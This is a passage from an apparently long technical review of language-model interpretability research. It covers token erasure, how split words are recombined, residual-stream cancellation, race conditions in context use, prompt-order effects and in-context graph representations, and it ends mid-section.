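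Feucht and colleagues used the effect to list the units a model seems to have learned, which they call its implicit vocabulary. They compared the probability that the probes gave to the correct token at layer 1 and at layer 9, and wrote δ for the drop. A sequence of n tokens gets the erasure score

ψ = (δ_last + Σ δ_inside − Σ δ_outside) / (1 + 2n)

where δ_last is the drop for the last token's own identity. The sums cover the two tokens before each position. Forgetting a token inside the sequence raises the score, and forgetting one that comes before the sequence lowers it. An algorithm then divides each document into non-overlapping sequences, taking the highest scores first.

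With Llama-2-7b, this method recovered 1,808 recurring sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles, including "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota". About 45 per cent were multi-token words or names, but the method found less than 2 per cent of all such words and names in the articles. With Llama-3-8b, it recovered 892 sequences, of which only 5 per cent were multi-token words or names, and others were phrases like "gold medalists".

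The score also measures something besides forgetting. For a two-token sequence, only two of the five terms increase with forgetting, so forgetting alone can't produce a score above 0.4. Yet "storm", which Llama-2-7b splits into two tokens, scored 0.716 in another sample. The rest must have come from the tokens before "storm", which became easier to read between the two layers.

Losing "astern" is hardly a loss of meaning, since the fragment has nothing to do with "northeastern". "Wars" is more relevant because it is a real word with a familiar meaning. But the evidence is still only that a probe failed to recover the token, and the vectors at the ends of names might store it in directions the probe did not learn to use. Feucht and colleagues reject the explanation that the probes had seen too few names, because then the probes should also have done worse on first and middle tokens. Last tokens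 might still use a special format, and a probe trained only on them would be a better test.

### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 and split them, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". At layer 30 of 32, they measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", which was split into "err" and "or".

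They then used activation patching on about 6,400 pairs like this one, in which the two words shared their last piece. Copying one early attention output from the successful word into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap, so the vector at "or" in "error" moved towards "poor". In pairs that shared the first piece, the same patch closed only 1 per cent, but patching the feed-forward output from the same layer closed 53 per cent. So attention carries information about the first piece to the last one, where the feed-forward layer combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and feed-forward layers had these separate roles in twelve models.

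The attention patch closed only about 6 per cent of the gap for ordinary pairs of words like "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure. This supports the view that joining the pieces of a split word is a special process, and that a preceding word does not normally take over the next word's vector in this way.

When the model fails to combine the pieces of a split word, it interprets the last piece on its own. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" next, apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". When the word was split into "ad" and "vanced", it predicted sensible continuations such as "technology".

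Successfully joining a word's pieces does not prove that the model has removed the original piece. The successfully joined words had an average similarity of about 0.95 to the intact word. A vector with that similarity can still have a component at right angles to the intact word's vector, with a length of √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 per cent of the vector's total length. Some of that component could encode the original piece.

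### Cancelling and overshadowing

As the "strawberry" example showed, a layer can cancel old information by writing its negative, or write so much else that the old information becomes negligible after normalisation.

Janiak and colleagues measured the first process in their four-layer transformer. To track how much of an earlier output b remained in the stream a, they used the projection ratio

a·b / ‖b‖²

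which is 1 when b is fully present and 0 when nothing is left along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads were responsible, together removing about 91 per cent of the output in the median case. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the first head's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to what the first head had written.

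This deletion is real, but it may not remove anything about the text. The first head's output favoured tokens such as "bottom" and "Church" just as much when the head received unrelated text, so that output carries little information about which word the model has read.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the stream it was added to. They interpret a negative cosine between the two as erasing what is in the stream, and a positive one as strengthening it. By this measure, after the earliest layers, the first half of the model mostly erased and the second half mostly strengthened. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same measure to other models and uses the change of sign to define a model's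 effective depth.

The measure describes the whole stream, though, so it can mislead about a particular meaning. Take the earlier vector for "strawberry", (3, 4), with fruit at 3 and product at 4. If a layer adds (−3, 4), it removes the fruit meaning completely, but the cosine is 0.28, which counts as strengthening. Adding (0, −1) instead gives a cosine of −0.8, which counts as erasing, even though the fruit meaning is unchanged. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses new features when a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones, and that overlapping features make the results harder to interpret. Their main measurements also come from only ten maths problems.

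Exactly cancelling a word's original meaning is difficult because each layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, which hides the vector's length. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). If the first number represents the fruit meaning, removing it requires adding −3 in one case and −30 in the other. A layer that can't predict the original length will remove too little or too much, so it is easier to outweigh the old meaning by adding something larger.

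Such additions make the stream longer. In GPT-2 XL, its length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer through most of the model. Over 36 layers it grows nearly fivefold, so an early contribution that stays the same size falls to about a fifth of its original share. Csordás and colleagues also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, but the layers' outputs grew more slowly than the stream. From around the middle of that model, each layer except the last few changed the stream much less. Growth therefore reduces the share of what is already in the stream, but it also makes it harder for later layers to change the stream's direction.

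### Suppressing a prediction

Some attention heads do suppress particular words. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. The head detects this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its score in the output, which makes "war" more likely.

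McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9 per cent of the head's effect to this mechanism. For about 85 per cent of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

The head writes to the vector at "and", where "love" is a wrong guess about the next word, and leaves the vector at "love" unchanged. Someone who applied the logit lens at "and" might see "love" fade between layers and mistake the dropped prediction for erasure of the original word.

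### How long the word stays readable

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find out when a vector stops resembling its own token and starts to resemble the next one. They tested Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. At each layer, they checked whether the current or the next token was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The switch came around layer 17 but varied by word. In one passage, "musical" still decoded to itself at layer 20, while "chord" stopped doing so at layer 11 and "into" at layer 7.

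A token can drop out of the top five and still be easy to identify with a trained probe. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to identify a word's lexeme, the base word shared by forms such as "walk" and "walked". When the tokeniser split a word, they used the vector at its last piece. The table gives the percentage accuracy of their linear probes on English at five depths.

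| Model | Start | A quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 84 | 74 | 67 | 62 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94 | 82 | 69 | 79 | 73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 98 | 93 | 87 | 83 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 95 | 77 | 81 | 78 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86 | 79 | 80 | 82 | 75 |

Both studies tested Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe still identified the lexeme 79 per cent of the time three quarters of the way through the model, after the logit lens has usually switched to the next token. The studies used different texts, and Li and Subramani tested only nouns, verbs and adjectives, which may be easier to identify than words like "into". Even so, the comparison suggests that the next-token prediction becomes more prominent than the current word without erasing it.

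In Gemma, the probe's accuracy fell to 69 per cent in the middle layers and then rose by ten points. If the word's vector had lost the word's identity by the middle layers, later layers could not have retrieved it from earlier positions, because the causal mask denies those positions access to the word. At best, they could have predicted it from the preceding text. So the vector probably still held at least some of the information that the probe failed to detect, in a form the probe couldn't decode.

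Li and Subramani are cautious about the lexeme results because probes trained on random labels did nearly as well. At the end of Llama-3-8B, for example, accuracy was 75 per cent on real labels and 63 per cent on random ones. They conclude that the probes mostly exploit surface correlations. This is a good reason to doubt that the vectors group "walk" with "walked", but not to think the word has been erased. Each word form had its own random label, so a probe could predict the labels only by recognising the forms. The 63 per cent accuracy is therefore evidence that the final vector still identifies many of the words.

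Some of the lingering information may hurt the model's performance. Lys and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to shrink the old stream before adding to it, and these models scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher on four benchmarks. The gains are small, and shrinking the stream weakens the context already in it as well as the original word, so the experiment does not show that keeping the original word hurt performance.

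### Recoverable in principle, readable in practice

The 2025 proof that different prompts almost surely produce different vectors seems to conflict with token erasure. Nikolaou and colleagues rely on several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer with at least one attention head in each block, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Its components are real-analytic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense. GELU and tanh activations qualify, and so does normalisation with a small positive constant in the denominator.
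- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The guarantee can fail if someone deliberately breaks these conditions, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Swapping those tokens then changes nothing. Coarse rounding can also make two vectors equal, although the researchers found no collisions in models with weights rounded to four or eight bits.

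The theorem also applies only to vectors that come from actual prompts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, because parts such as normalisation can map different inputs to the same output. They are invertible when the inputs are restricted to language.

Two vectors can be different but still close together. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last, all far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. But the vectors usually grow longer with depth, and layers normalise them before using them, so the increase in distance does not mean that the prompts are easier to distinguish in later layers.

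A word can be recoverable even when a linear probe fails. Suppose, for example, that a vector has only one number. After one text, "cat" gives 1.01 and "dog" gives 1.02. After another text, "cat" gives 2.01 and "dog" gives 2.02, and so on for many texts. No two values are the same, so anyone who knows the preceding text can identify the word. A linear probe has to use a single threshold for all the texts, and with many texts it does little better than guessing.

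The recovery algorithm SIPIT has an advantage over the probe because it always knows the preceding text. Given the vectors from every position at one layer, it recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not what causes a probe to fail.

At the end of GPT-2 Small, Li and Subramani's linear probe identified the lexeme 53 per cent of the time, but a small neural network trained for the same task did so only 7.5 per cent of the time. The information was clearly there, but the supposedly more powerful probe failed to extract it.

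A successful linear probe is more useful than the theorem for predicting what the model will do. Attention heads also apply linear maps to the normalised vector, so they can probably use information that a linear probe reads easily, but they can't run a search like SIPIT's. A failed probe is less informative, because the model's own weights may read directions that the probe missed. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) studied Llama-2-7b, one of the two models that showed token erasure, and transformed its vectors using the weights of heads that copy literal tokens. This brought out information about word forms, so that "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" gave "dancing".

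Csordás and colleagues also tested whether the model still needs the word. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average and measured how much the predicted answer changed. In an arithmetic problem, every token mattered until about the middle of the model, and replacing its vector after that made little difference. The result was less clear for a question that required combining two facts, but replacing vectors in the second half of the model again had little effect. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a vector can still identify its word in the upper layers after the answer has stopped depending on that vector.

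## Can context reach a word too late to change the answer?

If "strawberry" took on its product meaning only after the model's answer had stopped depending on the word's vector, the new meaning would not affect the answer, even if it had completely replaced the fruit meaning. A definition can also come too late in the text, because the causal mask prevents it from changing the vectors of earlier words.

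### A definition that follows the word

Suppose a prompt contains the question of whether strawberry needs watering, followed by an explanation that strawberry is a new product. The model can still answer correctly, since every token after the explanation can attend to both the explanation and the word. But it has to combine them at those later tokens, using a vector for "strawberry" that still represents the fruit.

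In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 decoder-only models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions with four answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent when the passage came first and 54.5 per cent when it came last, about the same as with no passage. The models could repeat the options correctly about 95 per cent of the time, so forgetting them was not the main problem. Five worked examples in the passage-last order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, so an unfamiliar format was not the main problem either.

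Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on.

| Order of the prompt | Change | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | none | 69.3 |
| Passage, question, options | options can't attend to the passage | 42.5 |
| Question, options, passage | none | 54.5 |
| Question, options, passage | option vectors copied from a passage-first run | 60.5 |
| Question, options, passage | options repeated at the end | 62.8 |

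The second row exaggerates the effect. The passage can't affect how the model reads the options in the third row either, yet accuracy there is 12 points higher, so some of the loss must come from the disruption itself. The copied vectors are also ambiguous evidence because they came from the middle and late layers, where the model may already have computed which option fits the passage. The patch may therefore have supplied the answer and not just a better reading of the options.

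Results from other architectures support the explanation. Flan-T5, which reads the whole prompt in both directions before answering, lost only 2.3 points when the passage came last. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention layers but reads from left to right, lost 18.5. The explanation doesn't account as well for the effect of the correct option's position. Accuracy fell by 22 points when that option was A and by 10 when it was D. Ok and Lee point out that D is nearest to the passage, but the mask hides the passage from all four options equally. A tendency to pick the last option when unsure could also produce this difference.

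### Reading the prompt twice

Repeating each sentence helped Llama 2 distinguish senses, and repeating a whole prompt should let the second copy of "strawberry" draw on a definition that follows the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. When the models answered without reasoning in writing, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and worsened it in none. The threshold for significance was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses.

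Repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, as expected from the causal mask. In a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the original prompt with full stops to match the length of the repeated one did not help.

That control may not work for newer models. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post about maths problems, reports that irrelevant filler, such as a row of numbers, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without written reasoning from 45 to 51 per cent. Repeating the problem had a similar effect. Extra tokens of any kind seem to let such a model do more computation, so a gain from repetition no longer proves that the model read any word differently the second time.

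Repeating the whole prompt doubles the memory needed for keys and values. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeats only the tokens that are hardest to predict from the preceding text. This kept most of the benefit across eight benchmarks and used 59.4 per cent of the memory of full repetition, which corresponds to repeating about a fifth of the prompt.

### When a later token reads too early

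Putting the cue first does not always solve the problem. In *Racing Thoughts* (2024), Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun proposed that a model can use its representation of a word to process a later token before context has updated that representation. They call this the race conditions hypothesis, after the software bug in which two processes run in parallel but one needs the other to finish first.

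One of their prompts mentions a fishing rod, then a bank, followed by a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature. To answer, the model has to use "fishing rod" to interpret "bank", then use that interpretation when processing the question's tokens. Both steps happen in the same stack of layers, and at each layer the question's tokens can draw only on the representation of "bank" at that layer. Suppose they draw on it between layers 10 and 20, but it doesn't clearly represent the river sense until layer 24. The answer then relies on an ambiguous representation of "bank", even though the correct meaning is present a few layers later.

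Lepori and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9b-it, a Google chat model with 42 layers, on three sets of yes/no questions. The first has 120 question pairs about 20 ambiguous words. The second has 741 pairs in which the prompt renames a country's capital, for example from Cairo to Beirut. The third has 240 pairs about professions, in which a cue such as "grandmother" shows whether a soldier is a man or a woman. The capitals set comes closest to testing overwriting, because its context contradicts something the model learned in training instead of just selecting a sense the model already knows.

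The two questions in a pair have opposite answers, and the pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and random guessing gives 25 per cent. Without distractors, Gemma scored at or near 100 per cent, but accuracy fell sharply on all three sets as the researchers added up to five unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The longest prompts had only about 100 to 200 tokens. For the later experiments, the researchers chose the number of distractors and the position of the cue that brought accuracy closest to 50 per cent, so that it could rise or fall.

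The researchers found signs of a critical window that closes around layer 20. The question's tokens paid most attention to the subject word, such as "bank" or "Egypt", in the middle layers. Logit-lens scores for "yes" and "no" at the last token did not distinguish successes from failures until about layer 20. When they blocked attention in groups of five layers, blocking attention to the cue lowered accuracy and blocking attention to the distractors raised it, but only in the first half of the model.

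The blocking experiment is the best evidence of the three because it changes the model's computation. It shows when the cue matters, but not necessarily when "bank" matters, since the question's tokens could also attend to "fishing rod" directly.

The researchers examined the vector for "bank" itself with a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). They copied the vector into a separate prompt, had the model describe it, and used another language model to judge which sense the description fitted. With distractors in the text, the correct sense tended to appear at later layers, as the hypothesis predicts. But for some of the questions that Gemma got wrong, the correct sense did not appear at any layer. In those cases, "bank" may never have absorbed the cue, rather than absorbing it too late.

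The method is also imprecise. Lepori and colleagues counted a word as resolved from the first layer that gave a correct description, so a description that was correct by chance could make the word seem resolved earlier than it was. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) warns that descriptions from shallow layers can be noisy and match the expected answer by accident.

### Moving a vector to an earlier layer

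If the model errs because its vector for "bank" doesn't yet fully reflect the context, replacing it with a better vector should correct the error. Lepori and colleagues first took the vector from a run on the same prompt without distractors and inserted it at the same layer in the run with distractors. They tried layers in the first half of the model, and accuracy rose on all three sets.

They then used back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had introduced it in *Hopping Too Late* for two-step questions, such as completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues tested back-patching on questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. With the best choice of layers, it corrected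 the answers to 32 to 66 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and the position.

In Gemma, Lepori and colleagues copied the subject word's vector from the second half of the model to the first half. Accuracy again rose on all three sets, even though no information came from another prompt. The copied vector passes through some layers twice, so the extra processing might have caused the improvement. To rule this out, they inserted the same vector at every layer between its new place and its original one, so that it stayed unchanged in between. The results were similar. This is good evidence for the race, because the late vector was already adequate and only had to be available sooner. They also replicated the experiments on Llama-2-13b-chat.

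Ghandeharioun and colleagues had found a similar cutoff in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. On 46 two-step questions, inserting the result of the first step worked best between layers 6 and 16. They suggest that late insertions fail because the model has already processed the second step and copied the result to the last position.

### How large is the effect?

The gains from back-patching are upper bounds. For each question pair, Lepori and colleagues tried roughly 120 combinations of source and target layer, and counted the pair as repaired if any combination gave two correct answers. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or 70 per cent, of the failed pairs would seem repaired. Biran and colleagues, who used the same kind of rule, report that all the answers that were already correct stayed correct, but they counted an answer as preserved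 if at least one combination of layers kept it correct.

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the gains were due to luck by adding random noise to the subject word's vector. Accuracy rose only slightly after more than 200 attempts per pair, so the number of attempts alone can't explain the gains. But the noise was only 1 or 5 per cent of each value, while a vector from layer 30 can differ greatly from one at layer 8. A more informative test would have been to insert a late vector for "bank" from a prompt about making a deposit. If that corrected just as many of the fishing questions, the river sense would not be the reason for the gains. They could also have chosen the layers using half of the questions and tested them on the other half to get a realistic estimate of the benefit.

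The evidence so far shows that an adequate meaning can arrive too late to change the answer, but not how many errors this causes. It also doesn't show that the familiar meaning is gone. The late vector for "Egypt" might still encode Cairo even when back-patching makes Gemma accept Beirut.

### Newer models and other designs

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example of this problem from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In it, a man takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini advised against wearing sandals at a river bank, but when asked whether the man would find an ATM at this bank, it said he very likely would. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this error much less often, but give no error rates.

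The example fits the race hypothesis rather poorly. Gemini's first answer contained the words "river bank", so "river" was available even to the shallowest layers when the model processed the next question. The model still followed the association between banks and ATMs.

They argue more broadly that if a conclusion at one token depends on a conclusion at an earlier token, it has to form in a higher layer, so a long chain of updates eventually runs out of layers. Some tasks have shortcuts that need fewer layers. For example, a transformer can check whether a sequence of n digits contains an even number of ones by combining the digits in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n layers. Working out the meaning of "bank" takes only two steps, so Gemma's 42 layers are more than enough. Gemma has difficulty with some prompts because its layers do the steps in an unhelpful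 order, and further training might correct that without a new architecture.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times. Mozer and colleagues point out that looping adds depth but still can't support an unlimited chain of updates. For "bank", though, one extra loop might be enough, because the layers that read the word would run again after the model had resolved its sense.

Other designs let shallow layers use results from deeper ones. *T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) feeds the middle-layer state of the previous token into the processing of the current one. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) lets lower layers attend to vectors from higher layers, which raised the accuracy of four models on five reasoning datasets. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change, computing a layer's keys and values from its output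 instead of its input. A later token then reads a more processed "bank", but at layer 10 it still can't read the layer-24 state of "bank".

Such connections can slow training. According to Mozer and colleagues, an ordinary transformer processes the tokens of a training text in parallel, whereas a model that can keep updating its state indefinitely has to process them in sequence.

### Writing the meaning down

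An ordinary transformer can also feed a result from its later layers back to its first layer by writing it as text. If the model writes that the man is at a river, "river" becomes an input token that all later tokens can read from the first layer onward. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning tokens as carrying state from one forward pass to the next in this way. When the reasoning mentions "bank" again, that new occurrence gets its own vector, computed with the whole prompt before it.

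Ok and Lee found that, in their 21 models, putting the passage last instead of first lowered accuracy by 14.7 points without step-by-step reasoning and by 7.5 points with it. But accuracy was lower with reasoning in both orders, and the gap narrowed because accuracy fell more when the passage came first. They warn that scores with and without reasoning are not directly comparable, since the scoring method changed too. The evidence is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, where the gap fell from 11.8 to 2.0 points.

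Leviathan and colleagues also found that repeating the prompt made little difference when models reasoned in writing. It helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and had no significant effect in the other 22. They expected this because the reasoning often begins by restating the prompt, which already gives the model a second reading.

A model can fail to use even a conclusion it has already written. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number from 1 to 100 and respond to guesses. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42. According to Mozer and colleagues, the chosen number was part of the model's input when it replied.

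## Can patterns of use alone give a familiar word a new role?

In the examples so far, the context either pointed to a sense the model had already learned or stated a new fact, as when a prompt renamed Egypt's capital. Park and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a new role for a word when the prompt only shows which words occur next to each other.

### A walk over sixteen words

They placed sixteen common words at random on a grid, which can be drawn like this.

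| apple | house | box | rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | milk | sand | math |
| car | plane | sun | code |
| egg | opera | mango | phone |

Two words are neighbours if one is directly beside or above the other. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, which produces text such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B read up to 1,400 words of this text and predicted the next word at each step. Little in its training makes "sand" likely to follow "milk", so it had to rely on the prompt. In this task, called graph tracing, a word's context meaning is its place among the other words.

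Park and colleagues also used a ring and a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice. For the ring, the prompt was a list of randomly chosen pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

### What the pictures show

The vector for "milk" also varies with whatever came just before it. To reduce this variation, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors at a given layer over the latest 50 tokens. They ran one prompt starting from each word, so that every word appeared at least once. They then applied PCA to these averages, which they call in-context representations, and plotted the first two components.

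At layer 26 of 32, the sixteen points formed a grid as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 words. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which the paper attributes to how often the walk visits each word. In a long walk, a central word with four neighbours appears twice as often as a corner word with two.

The ring had ten foods, including apple, orange, onion and carrot. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as expected for two fruits. By about layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their places in the ring. Park and colleagues describe this as the deeper layers overriding what the model learned in training.

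The same picture could also appear if both words kept their fruit meaning. Suppose "apple" is (3, 4) and "orange" is (3, −4), where the first number measures how strongly the vector points to fruit and the second gives a position on the ring. A plot of only the second number would put the words at opposite ends, even though both have a fruit value of 3.

PCA also tends to pick out an arrangement that all the words share. The familiar meanings of sixteen unrelated words are probably spread over many directions, while the grid takes up only two. Suppose the familiar meanings contribute one unit of variance in each of the 15 directions in which sixteen points can vary, and the grid adds three units in each of two of them. The grid accounts for only 6 of the 21 units, or 29 per cent, but a plot of the first two components still shows a clean grid.

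### Measuring the fit

To measure the fit without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words' vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A lower energy means that neighbours are closer together.

In a small example, four words form a ring, A–B–C–D–A, and their vectors sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the vectors are in ring order, each of the ring's four edges has length 1, and the squared lengths sum to 4. If B and C swap places, the edges A–B and C–D become diagonals with a squared length of 2, and the sum rises to 6. The formula counts each edge twice, once from each end, so it gives 8 and 12.

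The energy would also fall if all the vectors shrank towards a single point. Park and colleagues rule out a complete collapse because the energy never reached zero and the words stayed apart in the plots. They also repeated the measurement on standardised vectors, with similar but noisier results. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* accounts for shrinkage by dividing the energy by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of words. In the example, that sum is 8 when each pair counts once, so the normalised energy is 0.5 in ring order and 0.75 after the swap. These values don't depend on the size of the square.

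In Llama, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions.

### A slow rise, then a fast one

Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gave to all valid next words. At "apple" on the grid, it is the probability of "bird" plus that of "house". On a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25, accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster after a fairly sharp transition point.

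A model could do well by remembering which words had followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues compared Llama with two simple versions of this strategy. One-shot memorisation succeeds if the current word has already appeared once, and two-shot memorisation if it has appeared twice. With n words drawn at random, their success rates after l tokens are

p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

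p₂ = p₁ − l (1/n) ((n − 1)/n)ˡ⁻¹

For 25 words and 50 tokens, these give 87 and 60 per cent. Neither curve matched Llama's two-phase rise, so Park and colleagues conclude that the model is probably doing something more interesting than copying.

This evidence is weak because both curves assume perfect copying, and Llama appears to learn more slowly than a perfect copier would. For sixteen words, one-shot memorisation would reach 96 per cent accuracy after 50 tokens. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* reproduced the grid experiment and found that Llama needed about 1,000 tokens to reach 90 per cent. On hexagonal lattices, Llama's accuracy was generally below both memorisation curves. An imperfect copier could produce these results, and the reproduction paper argues that a known copying circuit explains them.

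Larger graphs also needed more context to reach the transition point. Park and colleagues report that this relationship followed a power law, so each doubling of the graph's size would multiply the required context by the same factor. But the grids they plotted had between 25 and 144 words, less than a sixfold range, so other curves might fit as well.

### Does the model minimise energy?

To explain these results, Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model in effect searches for vectors with low Dirichlet energy as it reads. They support this with a link to spectral embeddings, a standard way to draw a graph.

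A spectral embedding gives each word a number, chosen so that neighbours' numbers differ as little as possible. The energy of a pattern of numbers is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, counting each edge once. Giving every word the same number has zero energy but carries no information about the graph, so the method uses the patterns with the next-lowest energy, each at right angles to the ones before. For the ring of four words, two such patterns are (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2. Each has an energy of 2, while the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 has an energy of 4. Using the first two patterns as coordinates places the words at the corners of a square, in ring order.

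Park and colleagues prove that if a set of vectors has the lowest energy possible while still varying by a fixed minimum amount in several directions, its first principal components are the spectral embedding. In Llama, the first two components matched the embedding with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, and 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

The theorem describes the end state, not how the model reaches it. Anything that makes neighbouring words' vectors more alike would lower the energy and could produce a similar picture, so the match is not evidence that the model searches for that state.

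Energy minimisation could also account for the sharp transition. If only some of the graph's edges have appeared in the context, they may form separate pieces, and the lowest-energy vectors then indicate only which piece each word belongs to. The full structure becomes visible once a large connected piece forms. In percolation theory, such a piece appears suddenly as links are added at random. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose and say that testing it would require graphs whose sizes differ at least a hundredfold. The analogy also fits the ring better than the grid. The ring's edges appear as random pairs, which can leave separate pieces, but the grid's appear along a walk. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the part of the grid covered so far is always connected.

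### The days of the week

Unlike unrelated words, the days of the week have an obvious familiar arrangement to look for after the context has rearranged them. Engels and colleagues had already shown that language models arrange the seven days in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues shuffled the days onto a new ring, linking only days that are not next to each other in the calendar. One such ring would be Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and back to Monday. They gave Llama random pairs of neighbours from the new ring and examined the days' average vectors at layer 21.

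The calendar ring remained intact in the first two principal components, and lines drawn between the new neighbours formed a star across it. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components, where the same lines formed a circle.

At first the model favoured each day's calendar neighbours. This tendency dropped quickly as the pairs contradicted it, and what remained faded slowly. With enough context, the model predicted neighbours on the new ring well.

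This is addition, because the average vectors contain both arrangements at the same layer. The first two components still show the calendar order, so context did not remove it. It is also behavioural override, because the model's output followed the new order even though the calendar order remained more prominent in its vectors. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments, describes context as overriding the familiar meaning by building a representation in other dimensions.

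Suppose each day's vector has four numbers, two giving its position on a calendar circle of radius 2 and two giving its position on a new circle of radius 1. The calendar circle then accounts for 4/5 of the variance and defines the first two principal components. A later layer can still use the new order if its weights act mainly on the last two numbers.

The calendar ring may still have become weaker. A PCA plot shows the ring's shape, but in this example the ring would still define the first two components even if its radius had shrunk from 4 to 2. Comparing its radius before and after the pairs would show whether context had removed part of it.

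It is also unclear how much of the new ring came from the prompt. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are in the week, the later components are circles too, with days two or three apart sitting side by side. The third and fourth components could therefore show a ring of non-neighbouring days before the model reads any pairs, and the new ring might happen to resemble it. However, Park and colleagues found that the energy in these two components fell as the prompt grew, which suggests that the context built or at least strengthened the ring. Plotting the same components before the prompt would show whether the ring was already there.

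### What ordinary context does to the week

The calendar ring's survival is less surprising given how the ring behaves in ordinary text. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on about 33,000 web excerpts that ended in the name of a day. They replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text.

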